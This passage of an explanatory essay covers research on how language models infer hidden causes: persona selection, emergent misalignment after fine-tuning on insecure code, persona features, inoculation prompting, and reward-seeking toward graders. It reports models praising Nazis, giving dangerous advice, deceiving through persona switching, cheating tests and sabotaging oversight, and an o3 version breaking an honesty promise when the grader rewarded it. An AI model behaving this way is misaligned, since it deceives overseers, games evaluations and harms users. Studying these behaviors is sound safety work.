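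Developers don't build a variable for the author into a language model. The network computes probabilities for the next word in a single pass and doesn't search for the author who best explains the text. It is a latent-cause model only if training has led it to infer the author internally, so the evidence has to come from its behavior and internal activity.

### Characters learned from text

Developers usually make an AI assistant in two stages. In *pre-training*, a network learns to predict a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and that post-training mainly refines one of them. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they present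 the idea as an old one that they named and gathered evidence for.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. The model predicts that fine-tuning on an answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In the strictest form of this idea, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule, and each example is evidence about who is speaking.

Some odd results fit well with the idea that language models infer what kind of author wrote their training data. Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, also said that the United States has 38 states. A guess that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century would explain both the bird names and the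 answer about states, while a rule about bird names would explain only the names.

Marks and colleagues consider the strictest form somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. It assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", which meant the preferred task, and 1% to "tails". The pre-trained network behind it typically assigned about 50% to each side in such tests. If Sonnet 4.5 were purely a text predictor with a new Assistant character, it should do the same, because the user tosses the coin.

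They also describe how a system could deceive people without simulating a dishonest character. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth. Someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception, because it comes from the switching.

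Anthropic says in a companion piece, *persona selection model*, that it is confident personas explain an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less confident that they explain all of that behavior, or that the explanation will hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

### What a rat learns when the shocks stop

If a learner treats training examples as evidence about hidden causes, the effect of a correction depends on which cause the learner assigns the correction to. Psychologists have studied this in rats. A rat that has heard a tone followed by a shock will freeze when it hears the tone again. If researchers then repeat the tone without the shock, a procedure called *extinction*, the freezing fades, but it often returns after a few weeks or after a new shock.

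Traditional models of learning have a single link between tone and shock. Extinction, in which the tone is played without the shock, weakens that link, so the models wrongly predict that the fear will not return. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) explains the return with latent causes. When the shocks suddenly stop, the rat infers that a new cause is at work. It learns about the new cause without changing what it learned about the old one, so the fear can return.

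A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this should happen. A rat has experienced 20 trials and assigned them all to one cause. The prior probability that the next trial has a new cause is 1/21, and before any evidence every shock rate is equally likely. If all 20 trials had a shock, the old cause predicts a trial without one with a probability of 1/22. A new cause predicts it with a probability of 1/2. After one trial without a shock:

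old cause: 20/21 × 1/22 ≈ 0.043

new cause: 1/21 × 1/2 ≈ 0.024

probability of a new cause = 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.043) ≈ 0.35

If only 10 of the 20 trials had a shock, the old cause, like a new one, would give a trial without a shock a probability of 1/2. The probability of a new cause would then stay at 1/21, or about 0.05. With just one earlier trial without a shock, it would be 0.22, compared with 0.35 with none. A learner that expects some exceptions can attribute another one to the old cause and revise its beliefs about that cause.

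Gershman and colleagues therefore tried to remove the shocks gradually. Rats first heard three tones, each ending in a foot shock. The next day they heard 24 tones. The standard group got no more shocks. The gradual group got shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A reverse group got the same number on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent before they stopped. No group got shocks on the last nine tones.

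In one experiment, the researchers tested the rats again 30 days later. In the other, they gave the rats two shocks without a tone and tested them the next day. The table shows how much of each tone the rats spent frozen.

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction, second experiment | After two new shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
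| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The second experiment is more convincing, because in the first even the standard group regained only 4 points. The reverse group matters most for the theory because it had as many shocks as the gradual group, so the order must have made the difference. Both groups that got shocks during extinction froze more than the standard group the next day, so the gradual procedure was not better at every point. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat that the first experiment had included by mistake, and the main result held.

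*Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* reports a similar result in rats when the shocks became weaker instead of rarer. Fear returned less often when the strength fell step by step, but not when the weaker shocks came in a mixed order or when the rats were switched straight to the weakest. The evidence in people is more limited. *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* (Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues, 2015) used blasts of air with pictures of a spider and a scorpion, and had only 31 participants. *The effect of gradual extinction training* was inconclusive because people in the gradual group still expected the unpleasant event when extinction ended.

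A language model that sorted its training examples this way could respond to an abrupt correction as the standard group did, behaving well in conditions like those of the correction but still applying its earlier lesson in other conditions.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior far outside that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. This broad misbehavior after narrow training is called *emergent misalignment*.

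How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the model, the data and the questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent. In their own experiments at OpenAI, Wang and colleagues produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

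Betley and colleagues trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is more informative because the model learned to produce the same code, and only the reason for it had changed.

Inference about the author would explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. When nobody has asked for flawed code, a malicious assistant writes it half the time and an honest one 1% of the time, by mistake. Each example multiplies the odds by 50:

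prior odds = 1 / 99

after one example = 50 / 99, a probability of 34%

after two examples = 2,500 / 99, a probability of 96%

If the user asks for flawed code to show to students, both kinds of assistant might supply it 90% of the time, so the odds stay at 1 to 99 no matter how many of these examples there are.

A third hypothesis is that the author is an assistant that plants flaws in code but is honest about everything else. This predicts the insecure code as well as the malicious-assistant hypothesis does, so 6,000 examples of code can't distinguish between the two. The choice depends on their prior probabilities, as it did with the coin and the end of the level. People have written far more about villains than about honest assistants with this one habit, so the malicious assistant has the higher prior.

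A system that explains examples by a hidden cause can therefore generalize bad goals as well as good ones. Through the same inference, a model can learn courtesy from a few polite dialogues or malice from flawed code. Good examples can also improve a misaligned model's behavior. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned. After they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave better.

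### Villains inside the network

The behavior alone can't show that a model represents a malicious character, so Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at any time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pre-training text, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice.

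Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 that had become more active and tested each by *steering*, which means adding the feature's pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a rude or lawless persona. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

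The toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model examined, and the change in its activity perfectly separated those models from the well-behaved ones. The feature also gave an early warning, becoming clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still gave no misaligned answers.

OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning began to mention characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the result suggests that the network already had a representation of the malicious character and training only had to select it.

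In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four models with public parameters. Steering a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad data also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. To see where the harmful features came from, the researchers searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the text most closely tied to those features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

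Steering shows that these features affect behavior, but calling them "personas" is an interpretation based on the text that activates them. No single feature accounts for the results. Training on insecure code, subtly wrong advice and obviously wrong advice each produced a different mix of harmful behaviors, and none matched the effect of any one feature. The models may combine several characters, or traits that don't form a character. Marks and colleagues add that features carried over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than features learned later, which would make the evidence for personas look stronger than it is.

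### Changing the reason for the same behavior

If the reason behind a training example matters, developers could deliberately change that reason. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to each training example, then left the instruction out when they used the model.

In a simple test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model did not use capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

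They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. An instruction saying that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors also reduced these answers, while a very similar one that did not mention errors had no such effect. In another experiment, the researchers taught a small model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish.

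In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a more realistic problem, *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by tricking the tests that check its code. Learning to cheat made the model misbehave more broadly. When the researchers stated in the training prompts that cheating was allowed, the broader misbehavior fell substantially, even though training still rewarded cheating.

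Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to infer an author. A model that already expects a behavior makes little error on examples of it, so training changes the model little. If an instruction raises the probability of a flawed line of code from 0.05 to 0.9, the gradient 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.1. Both this explanation and author inference predict that only a relevant instruction will work. They may also describe the same process, since an instruction reduces surprise only if the model can infer what kind of assistant would follow it.

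The remedies are less complete than they first looked. Dubiński and colleagues tested several of them twice, once with the standard questions and once with prompts that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, these prompts asked for the answer as a Python string. For the model trained on code for teaching, they mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

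| Model and training | Standard questions | Prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
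| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The control that seemed harmless in the original study was therefore misaligned, at least in GPT-4.1. In GPT-4o, the rate with the teaching prompt was only 0.3%.

These results resemble what happened to the rats. A model can pass the standard questions because it has learned that one kind of Assistant answers chats and another writes code. But the correction in the fifth row worked better than the comparison with the rats suggests. Although it followed the bad training abruptly, it left a rate of only 0.41%, while mixing good and bad examples left rates above 20%. One difference is that the rats heard the same tone in the same box throughout. Chats and code look very different, so a model that sees both from the start has a clear cue for keeping the two lessons separate.

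Inoculation can also create a new trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual format as those answers. The researchers then trained it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In 7 of 10 training runs, the model used the name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent. When the instruction was present, it used the name nearly every time. Instructions with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered the name too, which suggests that the model was relying on a few familiar words rather than carefully inferring who the author was.

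Models trained on their own answers gave somewhat fewer misaligned answers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When the same instruction later accompanied unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and about 22% if another model had written them. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so MacDiarmid and colleagues' models may have been less prone to this problem, but the experiment gives no reason to think they were free of it.

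### Other explanations for the spread

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's earlier safety training. If so, the model need not infer that a villain wrote the training data, because the harmful behavior was already there and safety training had been suppressing it. Wang and colleagues have evidence against this as a full explanation. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had little safety training to lose. With reinforcement learning, the version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one, so safety training does seem to offer some protection there.

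In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, specific to cheating. They suggest that a model rewarded for shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. It can then use that knowledge elsewhere, by hiding its intentions or tampering with tests. In this case the model generalizes a strategy, which need not belong to a malicious character.

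The two accounts predict different patterns of misbehavior. A model that had adopted a villain persona should misbehave in all kinds of situations, while one that had learned to satisfy evaluators should misbehave mostly where doing so could raise its score. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, and the result was closer to the second pattern. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active, so the result doesn't rule out the first account.

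### Training that favors the grader

Reinforcement learning gives a model another hidden cause to infer, the automated process that scores its answers (the *grader*). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper is by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception.

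Such a model is hard to recognize because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of programming and the users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

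gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

The gap is negative for a model that serves its users and positive for one that serves the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the models could not copy a described behavior. The parties' preferences had to conflict because, in early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues tried the final method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it correctly identified the intended party for each model.

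They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed little.

One test had the model promise its supervisor that it would be honest and then gave it a task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

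| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read the documents, the late version broke the promise about 87% of the time. It was more honest than the other version when it believed that honesty would score well. Its honesty depended on that belief, so a test that appeared to reward honesty would have made it look safe.

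Højmark and colleagues also measured gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. The average gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests. The larger gap supports the idea that learning to cheat teaches a model about evaluators in general.

The late o3 version had a representation of what its developers wanted. The documents described what they wanted, and the model's written reasoning sometimes acknowledged that this conflicted with the grader. The model met the first two of the three conditions but failed the third, because its behavior followed the grader. Inferring what people value from their behavior is difficult, but solving that problem would not have changed whether the model followed its developers' wishes or the grader.

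Varied training levels fixed the coin agent because some of them separated the coin from the wall. The grader is a harder case. Wherever it agrees with the developers, both goals earn the same reward, and wherever it disagrees, the reward goes to the model that follows the grader. Suppose that a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to follow its developers' intentions as to follow the grader, and that the grader makes mistakes in 20 of 1,000 tasks. In each of those 20, let the rewarded behavior have a probability of 0.9 under the grader's goal and 0.5 under the developers' goal (all these numbers are invented). If training worked like Bayes' rule, the odds would become

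(1 / 1,000) × (0.9 / 0.5)^20 ≈ 127

in favor of the grader. The other 980 tasks would have no effect.

Reinforcement learning doesn't literally follow Bayes' rule, and some researchers describe it with equations from evolutionary biology instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behavior will spread from two quantities that developers can measure before reinforcement learning begins. These are π, the share of the model's attempts that show the behavior, and Ā, the average advantage in reward that those attempts have over others:

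gain in log-weight per batch = constant × π · Ā

A behavior that appears in 20% of attempts therefore initially grows ten times as fast as an equally rewarding one that appears in 2%. Both quantities together predicted the outcome better than the initial share alone.

A behavior can spread even if the reward never depends on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulated system whose reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. The researchers gave some actions an extra trait, which became more common during training when it tended to occur in better actions and rarer when it tended to occur in worse ones. A trait that no action showed could not spread, even if it would have been useful. Once a trait has spread, further training may not remove it, just as the maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*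 kept preferences from their first goal.

Variety in training may even favor reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* argues this with a mathematical toy model, and van der Weij and colleagues make a similar prediction in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). A habit that works in one environment is reinforced only when the model trains there, while working out what the grader rewards is reinforced in every environment.

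For example, suppose that each environment has a suitable habit that starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and that each round of training multiplies the weight of whatever earns reward by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the developers spread the same 1,000 rounds evenly over ten environments, each habit gains from only 100 of them, while reward-seeking gains from all 1,000. Reward-seeking then grows by an additional factor of 1.01^900, or about 7,700, and ends up nearly eight times as common as each habit.

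This example leaves out a third general strategy, doing what the developers intend, which would also gain in every environment with a correct grader. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because they follow a single training run and don't compare runs with more and less varied environments.

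## Inferring what a person values from what they do

The o3 models that sided with their grader had read documents stating what their developers wanted. But usually nobody has written down everything a person wants, so a system meant to help that person has to work out much of it from their behavior. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a family of methods for doing this. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and searches for behavior that earns a high total, whereas IRL starts with the behavior and searches for the reward function that would explain it.

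IRL is therefore a latent-cause model in which the behavior is the observation and the reward function is the hidden cause. The counterpart of a decoder is the *behavioral model*, an assumption about how someone with given wishes acts. IRL inverts it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · P(a₂ | s₂, R) · … · P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Here R is the reward function, s is a situation and a is the action the person took in it. A common behavioral model, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that people usually choose well but make random mistakes:

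P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two drinks is worth 1 point more than the other, a person with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time.

Inferring values can be compared with a direct mapping, *imitation learning*, which copies what people do without modeling their reasons. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans point out that copied behavior is hard to carry over to a system with different tasks and abilities, such as from 1930s drivers to a self-driving car. The drivers' wish to arrive quickly without hitting anyone would carry over more easily, if a system could infer it.

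### Good predictions from a wrong preference

Nobody observes a reward function directly, so developers usually check an inverse reinforcement learning system by how well it predicts behavior. Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a mis-specified model can predict well and still get the latent variable wrong. His example is a model of drink purchases that has no information about the temperature outside.

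Suppose, with invented numbers, that people buy a cold drink instead of a hot one 80% of the time on hot days and 20% of the time on cool days. Three quarters of the recorded purchases are from hot days. The overall share of cold drinks is then

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

A model that explains every purchase by one fixed preference will estimate log-odds of ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62 in favor of cold drinks. This gives a 65% chance that a purchase is a cold drink, which is right on average for new purchases from the same mix of days. In winter the model still predicts 65%, but the true chance is 20%.

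The inferred preference of 0.62 is wrong on both hot and cool days. The real log-odds of choosing a cold drink are about 1.39 when it is hot and −1.39 when it is cool. More data from the same mix of days would only make the model more certain of 0.62, so this is not overfitting, where a model fits noise because it has too little data. Steinhardt compares the problem to fitting a straight line to a curve. For y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and a slope of 5 between x = 2 and x = 3, however many points there are.

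Extra information can introduce a shortcut. Suppose the café puts tables outside on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones, and the model can use whether the tables are out. It will predict 78% cold drinks on days with tables and 35% on days without, which fits the data better. If the café put its tables out in winter, the model would predict 78%, even further from the true 20%. Steinhardt warns that calling a variable "utility" doesn't make it match what anyone wants.

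### Mistakes about what people know and plan

A behavioral model can also be wrong about what a person could do, what they knew and what they were planning. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has closed. A model that assumes people know everything relevant would infer that the person wanted a walk. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to want to reset it.

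Steinhardt and Evans also ran IRL on an imaginary procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random mistakes. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the model's estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because the model attributed the whole sequence to random mistakes. A second model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give extra weight to the present, so that work always looks more attractive tomorrow than today. This model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

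A wrong explanation can also predict better than a nearly correct one. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is wrong about only one day. A model with the right goal but small errors about the plan might be wrong about, say, three. Training that rewards only accuracy would then favor the model with the wrong goal. If a shortcut to the goal became available, that model would predict that the person would keep doing the boring work.

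Steinhardt and Evans argue that a closer look at how a person works wouldn't necessarily reveal their goal, because a model with the right underlying structure doesn't always predict best. In their example, models that treated language as a simple chain of words predicted text better than models built on grammar, although linguistic theory describes sentences as trees. Long-term plans are also hard to see in the available data. A company may have records of someone reading course notes online every day, but probably not of the exam they passed or the job it led to.

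### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically which errors in a behavioral model IRL can tolerate. They assume unlimited data and a finite number of situations and actions. They judge the learned reward function by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function. The stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward function does.

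| Assumption about the person | Errors that keep the best policies correct | Errors that keep the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best ones are always the likeliest | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy (seeks reward but also values keeping choices random) | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

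A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. If a person picks one of two drinks 95% of the time, that drink could be better by 1 point with β = 3 or by 3 points with β = 1.

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of random mistake but not systematic ones like Alice's. On each of the first eight days, her most likely action was to wait, when she would have done better to start work.

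Under any of the three assumptions, a wrong *discount rate*, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, can lead to wrong inferences about what a person values. Suppose a person's rate is 0.9 and they choose 10 points now over 15 points in five steps, which are worth only about 8.9 points to them now (15 × 0.9⁵). A model that assumes no discounting will infer that the later reward is worth less than 10 points to this person. If both rewards became available immediately, it would recommend the 10-point reward, although the person would prefer the 15-point one. A wrong model of how the environment responds to actions can also lead to wrong inferences under any of the three assumptions.

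These results require exactly the same best policies or exactly the same ranking, so a small error might still do only a little damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the learned and true reward functions, and concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the learned reward. This limits what IRL can guarantee, but a particular system may do better, especially if its developers know enough about the true reward to rule out the worst cases.

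A learned reward function can fail in an environment that responds differently to actions, even if the behavioral model is correct. For example, a vending machine might give tea half the time and coffee the other half. Someone who values tea at 10 points and coffee at 0 will press the button exactly as often as someone with the opposite tastes, because a press is worth 5 points on average to both, so no record of the machine's use could distinguish them. If a mechanic then repairs the machine so that it always gives tea, a press is worth 10 points to the first person and nothing to the second.

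### Richer models and more varied data

One commenter on Steinhardt's essay replies that an AI capable of learning human values would also be capable of science. If a straight line clearly didn't fit its data, it would try other kinds of model until one did. In the drinks example, it could notice that purchases vary more from day to day than a fixed preference allows, add temperature to its model and recover the figures of 80% and 20%. The second model of Alice supports this, since allowing for one human bias was enough to avoid the worst mistake. Another commenter doubts that a fully correct model of a person is possible, because it might have to include every neuron.

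However, a system can't simply learn people's biases and wishes together. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that behavior alone can't determine both the reward function and the behavioral model, even for a learner that favors the simplest combination. For instance, someone who likes cold drinks and always chooses the option they like most buys the same drinks as someone who hates them and always chooses the option they like least.

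Steinhardt suggests judging a latent variable by whether it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including ones that never occurred. For example, a fixed preference for cold drinks would fail this test if the situations included winter. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a system this way, because developers normally can't observe what people would have done in other circumstances.

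Even unlimited data of this kind might not be enough. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. Bob may be addicted without valuing smoking at all, yet the theory that he values it predicts his behavior accurately in many circumstances. An assistant that respected his values would not offer him cigarettes at random moments. One proposal is to give more weight to choices that people make after long reflection or after trying the alternatives. Steinhardt and Evans think it is still hard to turn this into a practical algorithm that learns safely.

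### Values that refer to a person's own model of the world

In all these examples, the system and the person describe the world in the same terms. *The Pointers Problem* argues that they may use different terms, in which case the AI's model may lack the variables that the person's values refer to. John Wentworth, who wrote the essay, considers this worse than the problem Steinhardt describes, because developers can't choose or correct a person's model of the world. An AI that adopted that model would also adopt its errors. The *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, in the world or in the AI's model corresponds to the variables in the person's model.

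Some variables in people's models clearly match variables an AI would have. Trees grow all over the earth, and studying one reveals something about others, so even an AI with a very different model would have a use for the concept "tree". Depression is harder to match. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI that modeled each symptom accurately might have no single variable for what people want to cure.

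Behavior reveals only part of what people value. Many people care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, so their choices can't show how much they care. Asking people to rank an AI's possible actions doesn't solve this, because they can't foresee all the consequences and some actions may not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern one.

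Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about values that behavior never reveals. He is confident that the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never met this person. People can make such predictions because many values serve more basic ones, such as health. If an outcome o matters only through its effect on another outcome x, its value is

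V(o) = [V(x) · P(x|o) + V(not x) · P(not x|o)] − [V(x) · P(x|not o) + V(not x) · P(not x|not o)]

Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to someone and not having it is worth 0. If the person believes that a vaccination lowers the risk from 15% to 5%, the vaccination is worth −5 − (−15) = 10 to them. A system that inferred that the person wants the vaccination to avoid the flu would have reason to expect them to want other protection against it, while a system that learned only that they want a vaccination would not.

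This method uses the person's beliefs, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when those beliefs are false, as when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless. He also assumes the third condition, that the AI's goal is to satisfy the values it infers.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that people don't have one fixed model of the world. They keep learning, so their values must already apply to many possible worlds. In the reviewer's proposal, a reward function r is defined on a coarse description of the world, and each detailed theory comes with a map ι from its own states to that description:

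reward(s) = r(ι(s))

For example, r could depend on whether a stranger is happy, and a theory about brains could map some brain states to "happy" and the rest to "not happy". An AI could then pursue the person's values using a much better theory than the person has. However, someone still has to supply the map, which is a large part of the original problem. The coarse description also can't change, even if it turns out to be wrong. Critics point out, too, that losing one variable may do little harm. For instance, someone who learns that ghosts don't exist will still want to protect their family.

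### Reporting the model's beliefs or a person's

Even if an AI has a variable that accurately represents what people care about, people still need a way to find out its value. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studies this problem, which it calls *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an imagined AI that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The AI's internal state might represent the tampering even though the camera footage would not reveal it.

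Suppose developers train a *reporter*, an additional component that answers questions using the AI's internal state. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two kinds of reporter that training could produce. A *direct translator* converts the AI's latent variables into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the observations alone. If tampering makes the cameras show happy people, the translator reports the tampering, while the simulator reports happy people.

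Both reporters give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so those questions can't distinguish between them. The training levels likewise couldn't distinguish between the coin and the wall. Human errors in labeling the training data favor the simulator, just as grading errors favor a model that follows the grader over one that follows its developers' intentions.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines a solution as a training strategy that produces a capable and honest agent. In its example, an AI receives a weather report that includes rainfall and temperature but not whether the sun was shining. If someone asks about the sun, the AI should give its own best guess.

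One idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or whose answers change when the AI's internal state changes. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that could earn this reward without revealing anything the AI had inferred. It would use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that a person would consider. If a person watching the video would put the chance of tampering at 1%, this reporter would report tampering 1% of the time, whether or not it had happened.

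*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and gives it information about their quality. After training, the model answers as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The approach relies on earlier evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, researchers found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true, without using labeled examples. The outcome depends on how the model generalizes to an evaluator better than any in its training. It could report what is true or what an unusually careful person would believe, and these differ when no person could detect the tampering.

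*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a language model's hidden belief about an event from many of its responses, much as IRL infers a person's values from their actions. It also tests how much of that belief can be learned by asking the model for a probability. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the responses. For weak models, it was much less predictive. This is good evidence that capable models' reports are consistent with the rest of their behavior. But a human simulator could be just as consistent, because all its answers could follow from the beliefs of one simulated person.

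### Reward models for language models

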